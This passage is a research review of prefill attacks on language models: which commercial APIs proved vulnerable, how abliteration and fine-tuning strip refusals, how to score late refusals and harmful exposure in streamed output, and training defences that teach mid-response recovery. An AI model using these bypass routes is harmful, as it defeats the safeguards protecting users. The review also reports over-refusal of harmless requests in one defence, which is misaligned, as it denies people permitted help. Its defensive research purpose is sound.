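Attention to the prefill early in the response therefore helps to sustain compliance, while later attention to it hardly matters. This is only part of the mechanism, since most responses still contained no refusal after this attention was cut. The test also cannot measure the prefill's effect on the first generated token, because the model computes that token directly from the end of the prefill.

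Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model, which has no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress. Cutting the early links reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the base version of a model with 7 billion parameters, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%. The prefill therefore seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text in the direction it has taken, which is also how Lyu and colleagues describe the problem. Safety training appears to add a weak tendency to return to refusal, which shows when the prefill's influence is reduced.

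Refusal could still be restored after a prefill. Kwon measured the average difference in internal activity between responses that refused and responses that complied, then added that difference to the internal activity during the first half of new prefilled responses. This restored refusals in 74% of cases, while a random change of the same size restored none.

All this evidence comes from small models. Prefilling also worked on safety-trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but less completely, as they still refused 24% and 15% of harmful requests, respectively. In the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting attention did not clearly bring refusals back. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in the largest models.

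A classifier that reads only the request cannot be misled by text added after it. Kwon's probe is not ready for this use, because it scored unsafe requests at 0.97 when their phrasing resembled its training data but at only 0.49 on average when they came from another collection.

### How providers responded

In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as services that let developers supply the start of a response. They ran their attack on eight configurations of commercial models, with these results on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

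| Model | No attack | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, filling in the middle of a text | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, continuing a response | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The low rates can have different causes. Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, while the Claude and GPT models mostly refused. When a model's interface had no official prefill feature, the researchers sent messages arranged the same way, but the service may have treated the supplied text as a finished earlier turn. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more informative because the model supported prefilling at the time and still complied with only 3.5% of the requests. A provider can apparently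 offer prefilling and still resist at least one family of attacks. The test used far fewer kinds of prefill than the 23 in the FAR.AI study, so the models could be more vulnerable than these rates indicate.

Anthropic has since removed prefilling from its newer models. It had already made prefilling unavailable when Claude used extended thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning before the answer. The *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 state that the new Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilled messages. According to Anthropic, neither do Claude Mythos Preview and all other models from Claude 4.6 on. The service rejects a request with an error if the last message is an unfinished one under the model's label. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that this rule still applied to the models of September 2026. Older models still accept prefills,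 and developers can still include messages from the model earlier in a conversation.

Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It does not mention attacks. For fixed formats, it now directs developers to a feature that forces the output to match a given structure. For a response that broke off, it tells them to quote the end of the partial text in a new user message and ask the model to continue. This moves the text from the model's answer to the user's message, where the Huawei comparison found that persuasive wording had much less effect, though none of these studies tested this use.

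The change also affected software that was not meant to prefill anything. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally for a while and then failed with this error. The user suspected that the tool had built a message history that ended with the model's turn.

### Why open models can't be protected this way

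A provider can reject a prefill because every request passes through its servers. With an open-weight model, the user runs the software that picks each token and adds it to the text. The model receives only the resulting sequence, which doesn't show which tokens the model sampled and which ones a person typed. A developer can publish the model with an input filter or software that refuses prefills, but the user can run the model without them.

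Any protection therefore has to be in the weights, for instance through training on responses that begin badly and recover. Even that protection is limited, because the user can also change the weights. Six steps of fine-tuning undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, and a technique called abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights directly. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of three models without any prefill and got attack success rates of 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for the non-reasoning Qwen3-Next and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are roughly the same as prefilling achieved when every kind of prefill was available.

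Which of the two routes gave better answers depended on the model. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful responses for clarity, completeness and depth, it chose the prefilled GPT-OSS-120B's response over the abliterated version's in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it chose the abliterated version's response in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. Making a model resist every prefill would block the easier route, which takes only a few lines of code, but people could still alter the weights or download a copy that someone else has altered.

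## Late refusals and how to score a response prefix by prefix

In tests by Struppek and colleagues, a judge who read only the final answers would have counted many successful attacks on reasoning models as refusals, because the harmful text was in the reasoning. The same problem arises without an attack whenever a response changes direction partway through, because a single verdict doesn't record what the response said before the change or how much of it there was.

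### Responses that change direction

Late refusals seem to be rare when nobody is attacking the model. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) came across them in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* while building a detector that recognises refusals by their opening words. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and always took the most probable next token. The detector missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model, but only 4.3% of those misses were responses that began by complying before refusing. If that share is similar for every model, late refusals made up between 0.1% and 0.9% of all refusals.

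That estimate could be too low, since the researchers stopped every response at 128 tokens and would have missed a refusal at token 200. It could also overstate the harm, because a response can open as if complying and decline before giving anything dangerous. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that models tend to finish the current sentence before they refuse, so the timing of a refusal also depends on grammar.

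A response can also refuse first and then comply, and a test that matches opening words will count it as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such matching with the verdicts of two judge models on a pool of mostly benign prompts. Matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but both judges found a refusal in only 20.9% of cases, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, matching undercounted refusals (7.0%, against 11.5% by the judges) because that model words its refusals more conversationally.

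This pattern looks much rarer on harmful requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, searched the first 400 characters of each response for refusal phrases. It estimated that responses that decline and then comply inflated its refusal rates by at most 0.6 percentage points. It searched only the opening because its scoring rule doesn't count a refusal that comes after a compliant answer.

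Some judging schemes ignore the order in which refusal and compliance appear. A judging prompt in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts any combination of the two into one class. But the two orders cause different mistakes. A guard that treats an opening refusal as a sign of safety will miss the instructions that follow it, while a check on how the response ends will miss instructions that came before a late refusal. *HaloGuard 2.0* labels mixed responses by their content alone, so a response that declines and then gives a procedure is labeled unsafe.

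The data may not show when a statement misleads until its qualification arrives, as in the earlier answer about bleach and ammonia. HaloGuard's developers mark a starting point for harm only in responses they have labelled unsafe. The cleaning answer would be labelled "safe", and so would every prefix of it, including the one that ends after the dangerous first sentence. None of these studies measured how often this happens. A developer could estimate it by taking responses that are safe as a whole, scoring each one after every sentence, and counting how many ever cross the threshold.

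### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Most of the evidence on harmful text before a refusal comes from reasoning models. *ReasoningShield* (2025) cited a finding that reasoning steps often contain more unsafe content than final answers. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how often the reasoning and the final answer differ in safety. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, the harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, split each response where the reasoning ended, and had GPT-4o judge the two parts separately.

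| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | 21.4% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe reasoning | 25.2% | 52.1% |

A test of the answers alone would have passed 46.6% of these responses, but more than half of those contained unsafe reasoning. On a second collection, JBB-Behaviors, 15.0% of responses had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, found far lower rates across 15 reasoning models, each tested on about 41,000 prompts. Two judge models rated the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on each of twenty safety principles. The reasoning or answer counted as unsafe if its worst rating, averaged over the two judges, was at least 4. Depending on the model, unsafe reasoning preceded a safe answer in 0.02% to 3.05% of responses, and safe reasoning preceded an unsafe answer in 0.03% to 1.69%.

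Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the rate of unsafe reasoning before a safe answer was 25.2% in one and 0.84% in the other. The thirtyfold difference must therefore come from the prompts and the judging. StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests, whereas most prompts in the larger pool drew responses with low severity ratings. A rating of 4 out of 5 is also a demanding threshold. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the threshold.

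In all 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning had a higher average severity than the answer. The differences were tiny (at most 0.028 on the five-point scale) because most responses got the lowest rating on most principles. The problem seems to be a small number of bad cases rather than a general rise in harmfulness.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 5,000 examples with separate labels for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In one example, someone asks how to hide mace from airport security, and the reasoning describes ways to conceal it before the answer refuses. In the dataset, 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. Two of the four models that wrote the responses were versions with their refusals removed, so these rates don't estimate how models normally behave. The dataset is more useful for testing guards.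 Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tried, 14 did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. Even when a guard's verdict was right, it could seldom identify the passage responsible. The best guard scored about 15 out of 100 for overlap with the marked evidence in the reasoning.

Judges have the same weakness, which limits how far we can trust the rates above. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses and compared six automatic judges with them. Every judge was less accurate on reasoning than on answers, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o, the most accurate, scored 90% on answers and 85% on reasoning. Because 15% of its verdicts on reasoning were wrong, the 25.2% figure could be off by many points in either direction. The five people also disagreed on some labels, with an agreement score of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

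Reasoning is hard to judge partly because harm often builds up gradually. *HarmThoughts* (2026) notes that a remark that an activity is illegal may show real caution before a refusal or serve as a disclaimer before harmful instructions. A single label for the whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning became harmful.

### Onset, trigger and exposure

Scoring a response by position requires knowing where the harm starts. *HaloGuard 2.0* defines this onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a procedure, the onset is the first character of the procedure.

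Let $a$ be the token at the onset, $g$ the token at which a guard triggers, and $r$ the token at which the model begins to refuse. Suppose the service sends each token as soon as the guard has passed it, and all the text from the onset to the refusal is harmful. The exposure is then

$$E = \max\big(0,\; \min(g, r) - a\big)$$

with $g$ set to infinity if the guard never triggers. Take a response in which harm starts at token 60 and the refusal at token 200, and suppose the response-level label is "unsafe":

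| Guard triggers at token | Response-level result | Harmful tokens released | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | Correct | 15 | 11 |
| 190 | Correct | 130 | 98 |
| Never | Missed | 140 | 105 |

A guard that triggers at token 75 gets the same response-level score as one that triggers at token 190, but the first withholds 125 of the 140 harmful tokens and the second withholds 10. At 50 tokens a second, the two triggers are only 2.3 seconds apart.

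The result could be worse than a tie. If the judge labels the finished response "safe" because it ends in a refusal, every trigger counts as a false alarm, and the guard that never triggers gets the best score.

The guard that triggers at token 20 does so before any harmful text appears, so it releases none. It may have correctly predicted that the response would become harmful, or it may trigger at token 20 of every response. We can only tell which by testing it on harmless responses.

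An error in locating the onset changes the measured exposure by the same number of tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, another guard for streamed text, generated continuations from every prefix, looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and used a language model to confirm the choice. This method can place the onset before any harmful words appear. If it put the onset at token 40 in the example, the exposures would be 35 and 150 tokens instead of 15 and 130, even though the reader received the same text. For their second training set, HaloGuard's developers avoided having to estimate the onset by choosing it in advance and writing responses around it.

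Exposure also counts all harmful tokens equally, although 15 tokens can contain the one quantity that matters and 130 can be padding. A test should therefore also report the highest harm score among the released prefixes, the measure used in the earlier definition of prefix-level safety. The formula further assumes that the system releases text immediately. With a hold-back buffer of 20 tokens, a trigger at token 75 would expose no harmful tokens.

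What stopped the response also matters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes between the model's own refusal, a provider's classifier that can stop a request before or during writing, and a filter on the finished text. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusals, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%. Counting every missing answer as the model's refusal would give almost four times as many refusals as the model wrote. A classifier that acts during writing may also leave a partial response, which needs its own score.

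### On time, late and missed

Labeling the exact point where a response becomes harmful is laborious, so researchers often label only the sentence. The best-known public test of timing is the response-location part of QwenGuardTest, a benchmark released with the Qwen3Guard models. This part contains 813 unsafe responses, each marked with the sentence where the harm begins.

The marked sentence often starts with neutral words, so its first token is a poor estimate of the onset. *Predict, Don't React* therefore measures timing against the end of the sentence. If $e$ is its last token, a detection is on time when $g \le e$ and late when $g > e$. If the guard never triggers, it has missed the response. In the example, if the first harmful sentence runs from token 60 to token 85, a trigger at 75 is on time and a trigger at 190 is late. The guard can trigger on time and still release up to 25 harmful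 tokens here, or more if the sentence is longer.

Because all 813 responses are unsafe, no flag can be wrong. A guard that triggered on the second token of every response it ever read would be on time in practically every case. F1 normally balances the harmful cases a guard catches against the flags that were correct, but with every flag correct it depends only on recall, the share of harmful cases caught:

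$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

The formula also makes scores look higher. A recall of 80% becomes an F1 of 89.

A more serious limitation is that 91% of the responses are harmful from the first sentence. A guard could catch all of those, miss every response that turned harmful later, and still get an F1 of 95.3, which is within the range of published scores. Only about 73 responses turn harmful later. If a guard caught 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish most guards. The benchmark is a reasonable test of how quickly a guard reacts to an answer that is harmful from the start, but it provides little evidence about how a guard would handle a response like the one in the example, which turns harmful at token 60.

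Harm often starts early in training data as well. In HaloGuard's first training set, only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm. A guard can do well on data like this by judging the request and ignoring the response. To check for that, the developers paired a safe response with an unsafe response to the same request and counted a pair as correct only if the guard got both right. A guard trained on the first set got both right in 13.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each response.

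The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses on which a guard triggers at any point. *Predict, Don't React* measures it on XSTest-Resp, which includes harmless responses that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. A guard for streamed text can raise a false alarm that a guard for finished text would avoid, because it may stop a response at an ambiguous prefix when the rest would have been harmless. The false-alarm rate should be reported with every timing score, since any guard can be on time more often by triggering more readily.

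### Attack success at each prefill length

The measures so far describe guards. For the model itself, the matching question is how often it goes on to do harm after a bad start of a given length. Take $N$ harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written in advance, and let the model continue from the first $k$ tokens of that answer. The attack success rate at length $k$ is

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x_i,\, \hat{y}^{(i)}_{1:k}\big)$$

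where $\hat{y}^{(i)}_{1:k}$ is the supplied opening for request $x_i$. $A(0)$ is the success rate with no prefill at all. The tester estimates each probability by letting the model continue several times from the same point.

Testing only one prefill length can be misleading. Suppose a model's rate is 1% at $k=0$, 5% at $k=10$ and 60% at $k=40$. A developer who tried only ten-token prefills would conclude that the model recovers well. Struppek and colleagues compared many kinds of prefill but left the systematic study of length to future work.

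The curve can also fall because the prepared answer is nearly complete. If the answer is 300 tokens long and the tester supplies 280 of them, the model has almost nothing harmful left to add. It may finish with a harmless closing sentence and count as safe without having refused. Plotting the share of continuations that refuse alongside $A(k)$ helps distinguish a model that recovers from one that has little harmful content left to add.

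$A(k)$ is conditional on the bad start, so a high value doesn't mean that ordinary users will often encounter the problem.

### A test that includes late onset

A sound test would vary the prefix length widely, for example 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens. This would expose a model that recovers only from openings as short as those it saw in training, or a guard that works only on the first sentence. Some cuts should fall mid-sentence, because models tend to finish a sentence before they refuse, and cutting only at full stops would make recovery look easier than it is. Some prefixes should also start harmlessly, or with a refusal, and turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues found that two safety-trained models usually continued the harmful text after such a turn.

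The prefixes should not come from the model's or guard's training data. Splitting one collection at random isn't enough, because both halves share topics, style and often the model that wrote them. A stricter test holds out whole categories of request and takes its harmful answers from a different model. Otherwise, a good score may only show that the model has learned to recognise certain phrases.

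Judges should then give one verdict on the continuation and another on all the text the reader received. Struppek and colleagues hid the prefill from their judges, so the judges could not blame the model for words that the attacker wrote. But a continuation that begins in the middle of an instruction can look harmless without the first half, so the judge of the released text needs to see all of it. Both verdicts can be correct even when they differ. If a model writes 80 harmful tokens by itself and then refuses, the continuation from that point is safe, which is good evidence that the model can recover, but the reader has still received 80 harmful tokens. Before relying on either verdict, the tester should compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on unfinished text and on reasoning, because accuracy on finished answers does not carry over.

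Harmless responses that resemble harmful ones need to be scored the same way, at the same prefix lengths. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of a response that opens with what one would first need to synthesise a compound, and could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. If a test includes all three, a guard that reacts to chemical vocabulary will do badly on it, as will a model that breaks off whenever a topic sounds dangerous. Matched pairs of responses to the same request are the best form of this test, because only the response can explain a difference in verdicts.

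Finally, the results need error margins that account for more than one source of variation. *Predict, Don't React* reports the spread over three training runs. For one guard, which missed 4.9% of responses, that spread rounds to zero, so retraining the guard would hardly change the result. The spread doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, which is about 1.5 percentage points either way with 813 responses.

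Prefixes of the same answer are not independent cases. Testing 300 requests at seven lengths gives 2,100 results, and at a success rate of 10% the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. If each request tends to succeed or fail at every length, the true margin is closer to the 3.4 points that 300 cases would give. Resampling whole requests, with all their prefixes, gives a margin that accounts for this dependence.

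Measuring a rare pattern takes a large sample. If none of 300 responses contains a late refusal, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is higher than every rate estimated from the study by Howard and colleagues. The tester should report the worst cases of exposure as well as the average. If a guard exposes nothing in 95 responses and 500 tokens in each of the other five, the median is 0 and the mean is 25, but five readers have received most of a page of harmful text.

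## Training models to recover from a bad start

In recovery training, a model practices stopping partway through a harmful answer, which standard refusal examples don't cover. Developers cut a harmful answer at a random length and train the model to refuse from that point. If this works, the attack success rate should stay low no matter how much of a harmful answer is already present.

### Refusing from the middle of an answer

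Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the paper that described shallow alignment. They collected 256 sets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to minimise

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is 0, so the model learns to refuse from the first word. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's responses $y'$, which discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

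The harmful opening is only context in this loss, so training doesn't teach the model to write such openings. The examples read strangely. In one, bomb-making instructions break off a few words into the first step, and the refusal follows with no full stop in between.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
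| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

All four test lengths lie within the range used in training, so the results don't show how the model would behave after 150 harmful tokens. The training also helped against attacks that leave the model to write its own opening. One such attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request so that the model starts by agreeing. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals.

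More recent work trains on a wider range of openings. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) builds 23 prefills for each harmful request, following the categories of Struppek and colleagues. Its measure of success is the model's compliance rate when the prefill is present minus its rate when the prefill is absent. This isolates the effect of the prefill, but a model that complies with every harmful request would get a perfect score of zero. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against people who edit refusals out of a model's weights. It includes recovery from a prefill as one of four terms in its loss and draws a new opening for every request at every training step.

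### A refusal at every position

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that models rarely refuse after the first few tokens of a response. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and looked for refusal words. These appeared within the first five tokens of 478 responses, and after that point in only two.

Their remedy, decoupled refusal training, has two parts:

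$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first part is the same as recovery training, except that the harmful answer can be cut off at any point. The second part raises the probability, at every position in the harmful answer, that the next token is "sorry". With a 200-token harmful answer, it therefore trains the model to start a refusal at 200 positions, while the first part does so at one. The second part trains only the first word of the refusal, but models need little training on the rest, since even base models usually continue a refusal once it has begun.

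Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-70B with several methods, including Qi and colleagues' recovery training, and judged the responses by hand. One attack removes the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and phrases the request as a text to complete. It succeeded 95.0% of the time after ordinary safety training, 25.0% after Qi and colleagues' training and 4.0% after decoupled refusal training. Another attack hides the request inside a programming task. Decoupled refusal training reduced its success rate from 86.0% to 21.5%, and no other method reduced it below 73.0%.

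A late refusal can be useful even when nobody prefills the response. In the programming attack, the request may look like harmless code, and the harm becomes apparent only as the model writes, so a model that can refuse only at the first word has to decide before it has the information it needs.

The gains also appeared in a model that already had safety training. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. Its scores also fell from 91.6% to 89.0% on school mathematics and from 97.8% to 94.3% on general instructions.

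### Starting again after a reset

A refusal in the middle of a response leaves the harmful text in place. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special reset token to the vocabulary so that the model can discard that text. When the model produces this token, it starts a new response, and the software later deletes everything before the reset. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new response, which can help it identify what to avoid.

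To make training examples, Zhang and colleagues cut harmful answers at random points until a guard classifier judged the opening unsafe. They first trained the model to write the reset token and a safe response after such openings. This had little effect, as the Llama-3-8B model then reset on only 0.2% of the safety test's prompts. They followed it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on two kinds of pairs. With $\rho$ for the reset token and a double bar for joining texts, these were

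$$h_{\le k} \,\|\, \rho \,\|\, r \;\succ\; h \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \;\succ\; r_{\le k} \,\|\, \rho \,\|\, h$$

where the response on the left is the preferred one. The first kind rewards a reset after a harmful opening, and the second penalizes a reset that abandons a safe response for a harmful one. In each pair, both responses begin with the same $k$ tokens. DPO compares the probabilities of the two responses, so the probability of the shared opening cancels out, and the first kind of pair doesn't directly make harmful openings more likely.

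After this second stage, 1.5% of Llama-3-8B's responses were harmful, compared with 5.3% for the same model trained without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 6.1% and 10.6%. The Llama model now reset on 49.9% of the safety test's prompts. Since only 5.3% of the comparison model's responses were harmful, many of these resets probably interrupted harmless text. On other tests, the models almost never reset.

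Later proposals delete less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) calls it wasteful to discard pages of text because of one toxic sentence, and trains the model to go back to any point and replace only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back, so it doesn't have to write out the passage it is replacing. The same paper found that a model trained on data made with the 2025 method did clearly worse on a general benchmark than an ordinary model.

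### What the reader has seen by then

A model that starts refusing at token 200 has already written 199 tokens, even if the finished response counts as safe. None of the three losses above penalizes the harmful tokens that come before the recovery, except through the examples that refuse from the first word.

Suppose that, once a harmful answer has begun, the model has a fixed chance $q$ of turning to a refusal before each further token. If the answer would otherwise run to $n$ tokens, the chance that the model recovers at all and the average number of harmful tokens it writes are

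$$1-(1-q)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1-q)\big(1-(1-q)^n\big)}{q}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of recovering at each token ($q$) and at most 400 tokens in which to do so ($n$), it recovers 98% of the time but writes 97 harmful tokens on average. If $q$ is 10%, it recovers practically every time and writes 9 on average. A test that measures only whether a model recovers would score the two almost equally, although the first exposes readers to about eleven times as much harmful text.

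Real models don't have a constant $q$, and we can't tell how large it is from the attack success rates above. Decoupled refusal training does target $q$, since its second part raises the chance of a refusal at every position. If an answer would have run to 400 tokens, recovery at token 200 is much better than none, but it isn't the same as a safe response.

The objection matters less for prefill attacks, because the attacker wrote the opening and learns nothing new if the model refuses immediately afterwards. The low attack success rates that Qi and colleagues report are therefore good evidence about prefilling, but weaker evidence about cases where the model writes the bad opening itself and a reader sees it.

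A reset token could remove the harmful text, but only if the interface deletes it in time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the software discarded everything preceding the reset after the response was complete. A streaming service cannot predict at token 10 whether a reset will come at token 60. It can hold text back, or it can send the text and delete it from the screen later, by which time the reader may have read or copied it. A program that ignores the reset token would keep the text from both before and after the reset.

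Zhang and colleagues measured an extra second, on average, before the first token of the final response. About half of the responses contained a reset, so each reset added about two seconds. At 50 tokens a second, that would be 100 tokens of discarded text, although their server may have run at a different speed. The one-second delay covers only the time until that first token, and a cautious service would need to wait longer to be sure that no reset was coming.

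Someone who runs an open-weight model can still read the discarded text, or can prevent the model from producing the reset token. When Zhang and colleagues made the token much less likely, the rate of harmful responses doubled.

### Suppressing harmful text without recovery examples

Two methods from 2026 make models more resistant to prefilling without training them on harmful openings followed by refusals. Kumar and colleagues, who developed the first, Staged-Competence, found that ordinary DPO already has some effect deep in a response. Their method keeps DPO's loss and changes the order of the training examples.

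For each training request, they let the untrained model write an answer. They then used a small language model to represent this answer $\hat{y}$, the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$ as vectors, and computed

$$m = \cos(\hat{y}, y^+) - \cos(\hat{y}, y^-)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. A large $m$ means that the model already answers more like the safe response, so the pair is easy. They sorted the pairs into three stages from easy to hard. Within a stage of $T$ steps, the share of pairs available at step $t$ is

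$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,t/T + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0$ at 0.01. A quarter of the way through, the model trains on the easiest half of the stage's pairs. DPO also limits how far a model moves from a fixed reference model, and after each stage the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next one.

Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful response, the average drop of 9.0 in log-probability (3.3 with ordinary DPO) makes a typical token about 8,000 times less likely. The success of prefill attacks fell much less dramatically:

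| Model | No safety training | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Strongly suppressing one harmful answer evidently still lets the model produce other wordings of it. It also doesn't teach the model to refuse after a harmful opening, which may be why the remaining rates of harmful responses are well above the 3% to 5% that Qi and colleagues reached by training on recovery examples. The comparison is loose because the models and judges differ. The judge in this test also read the 20-token prefill together with the continuation, so it may have counted some successful recoveries as harmful.

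Neither change to DPO was enough by itself. On Qwen3-8B, updating only the reference model reduced the success rate of prefill attacks to 43.0%, and expanding only the pool of examples reduced it to 44.6%.

Coalson and Hong (2026) based the second method, presented in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, on how refusal works inside a model. A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, and harmful requests shift it in a characteristic direction. In the four models they examined, removing that direction alone disabled most refusals. They call this fail-open because the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails.

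To build in redundancy, Coalson and Hong trained models in up to ten rounds. In each round they find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. They then remove it, together with all the directions from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. If $u$ is the internal activity at a token and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the removed directions, the model continues with

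$$u' = u - QQ^{\top}u$$

A second loss keeps the model's responses to harmless requests close to the original ones. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to only 1%.

Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Llama-3-8B, with a rate between 83.5% and 87.5%, accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points. The other four models average about 6%, and three of them (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B) were never above 5.5%.

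### Why the gains differ between models

The same Llama-3-8B was the most resistant of the five models to attacks that only change the request, which succeeded against it an average of 0.5% of the time. Its training had worked against those attacks, but every refusal in the training data started at the first token, so it had no examples of stopping later. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on prefills. Their results don't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models generalized to prefills and this one didn't.

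In other cases the training may hardly have changed how the model refuses. Coalson and Hong also applied recovery training to all five models, and on Gemma-2-9B the average success rate of six attacks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. One attack, which scrambles the word order of the request, still succeeded 82% of the time. It reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When the researchers restored that activity, the attack's success rate fell to zero, so the model apparently still relied on that direction to refuse, as it had before the training.

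Training settings that work for one model can fail on another. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with four published defences that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B. With the Llama settings, the resulting models scored no differently from the original Qwen3-8B. DPO needed a higher learning rate and more passes through the data. Another method depended on the size of the model's internal activity, which they measured at 182 for Qwen3 and 10 for Llama. Using the same settings for every model can therefore make a model seem resistant to the training when the settings are unsuitable.

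The source of the training text also matters. Coalson and Hong usually let each model write its own refusals and harmless answers. For Gemma-2-2B, this gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate than using responses written in advance, mostly by another model. They suspect that a model trained on text it didn't write learns the style of that text along with the refusals.

### Deciding before the reader sees anything

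If the opening of a response largely determines the rest, a developer can also put a safety decision there. Ma and colleagues do this in ShallowDefend to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before each reply, the model writes one line on what the user seems to want and one saying whether it will comply or refuse. A service can remove both lines before showing the reply.

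The model was trained on conversations built from requests known to be harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the decision in the last turn matches the type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply. A model could in principle write "refuse" and then comply, but forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training.

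The decision line was the essential part. When Ma and colleagues trained models without it, safety fell on every test, while leaving out the line about the user's intent did much less damage. Overall, the training made models considerably safer, but they also refused many more of the requests in XSTest and XSB, two collections of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Safe replies under attack | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
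|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
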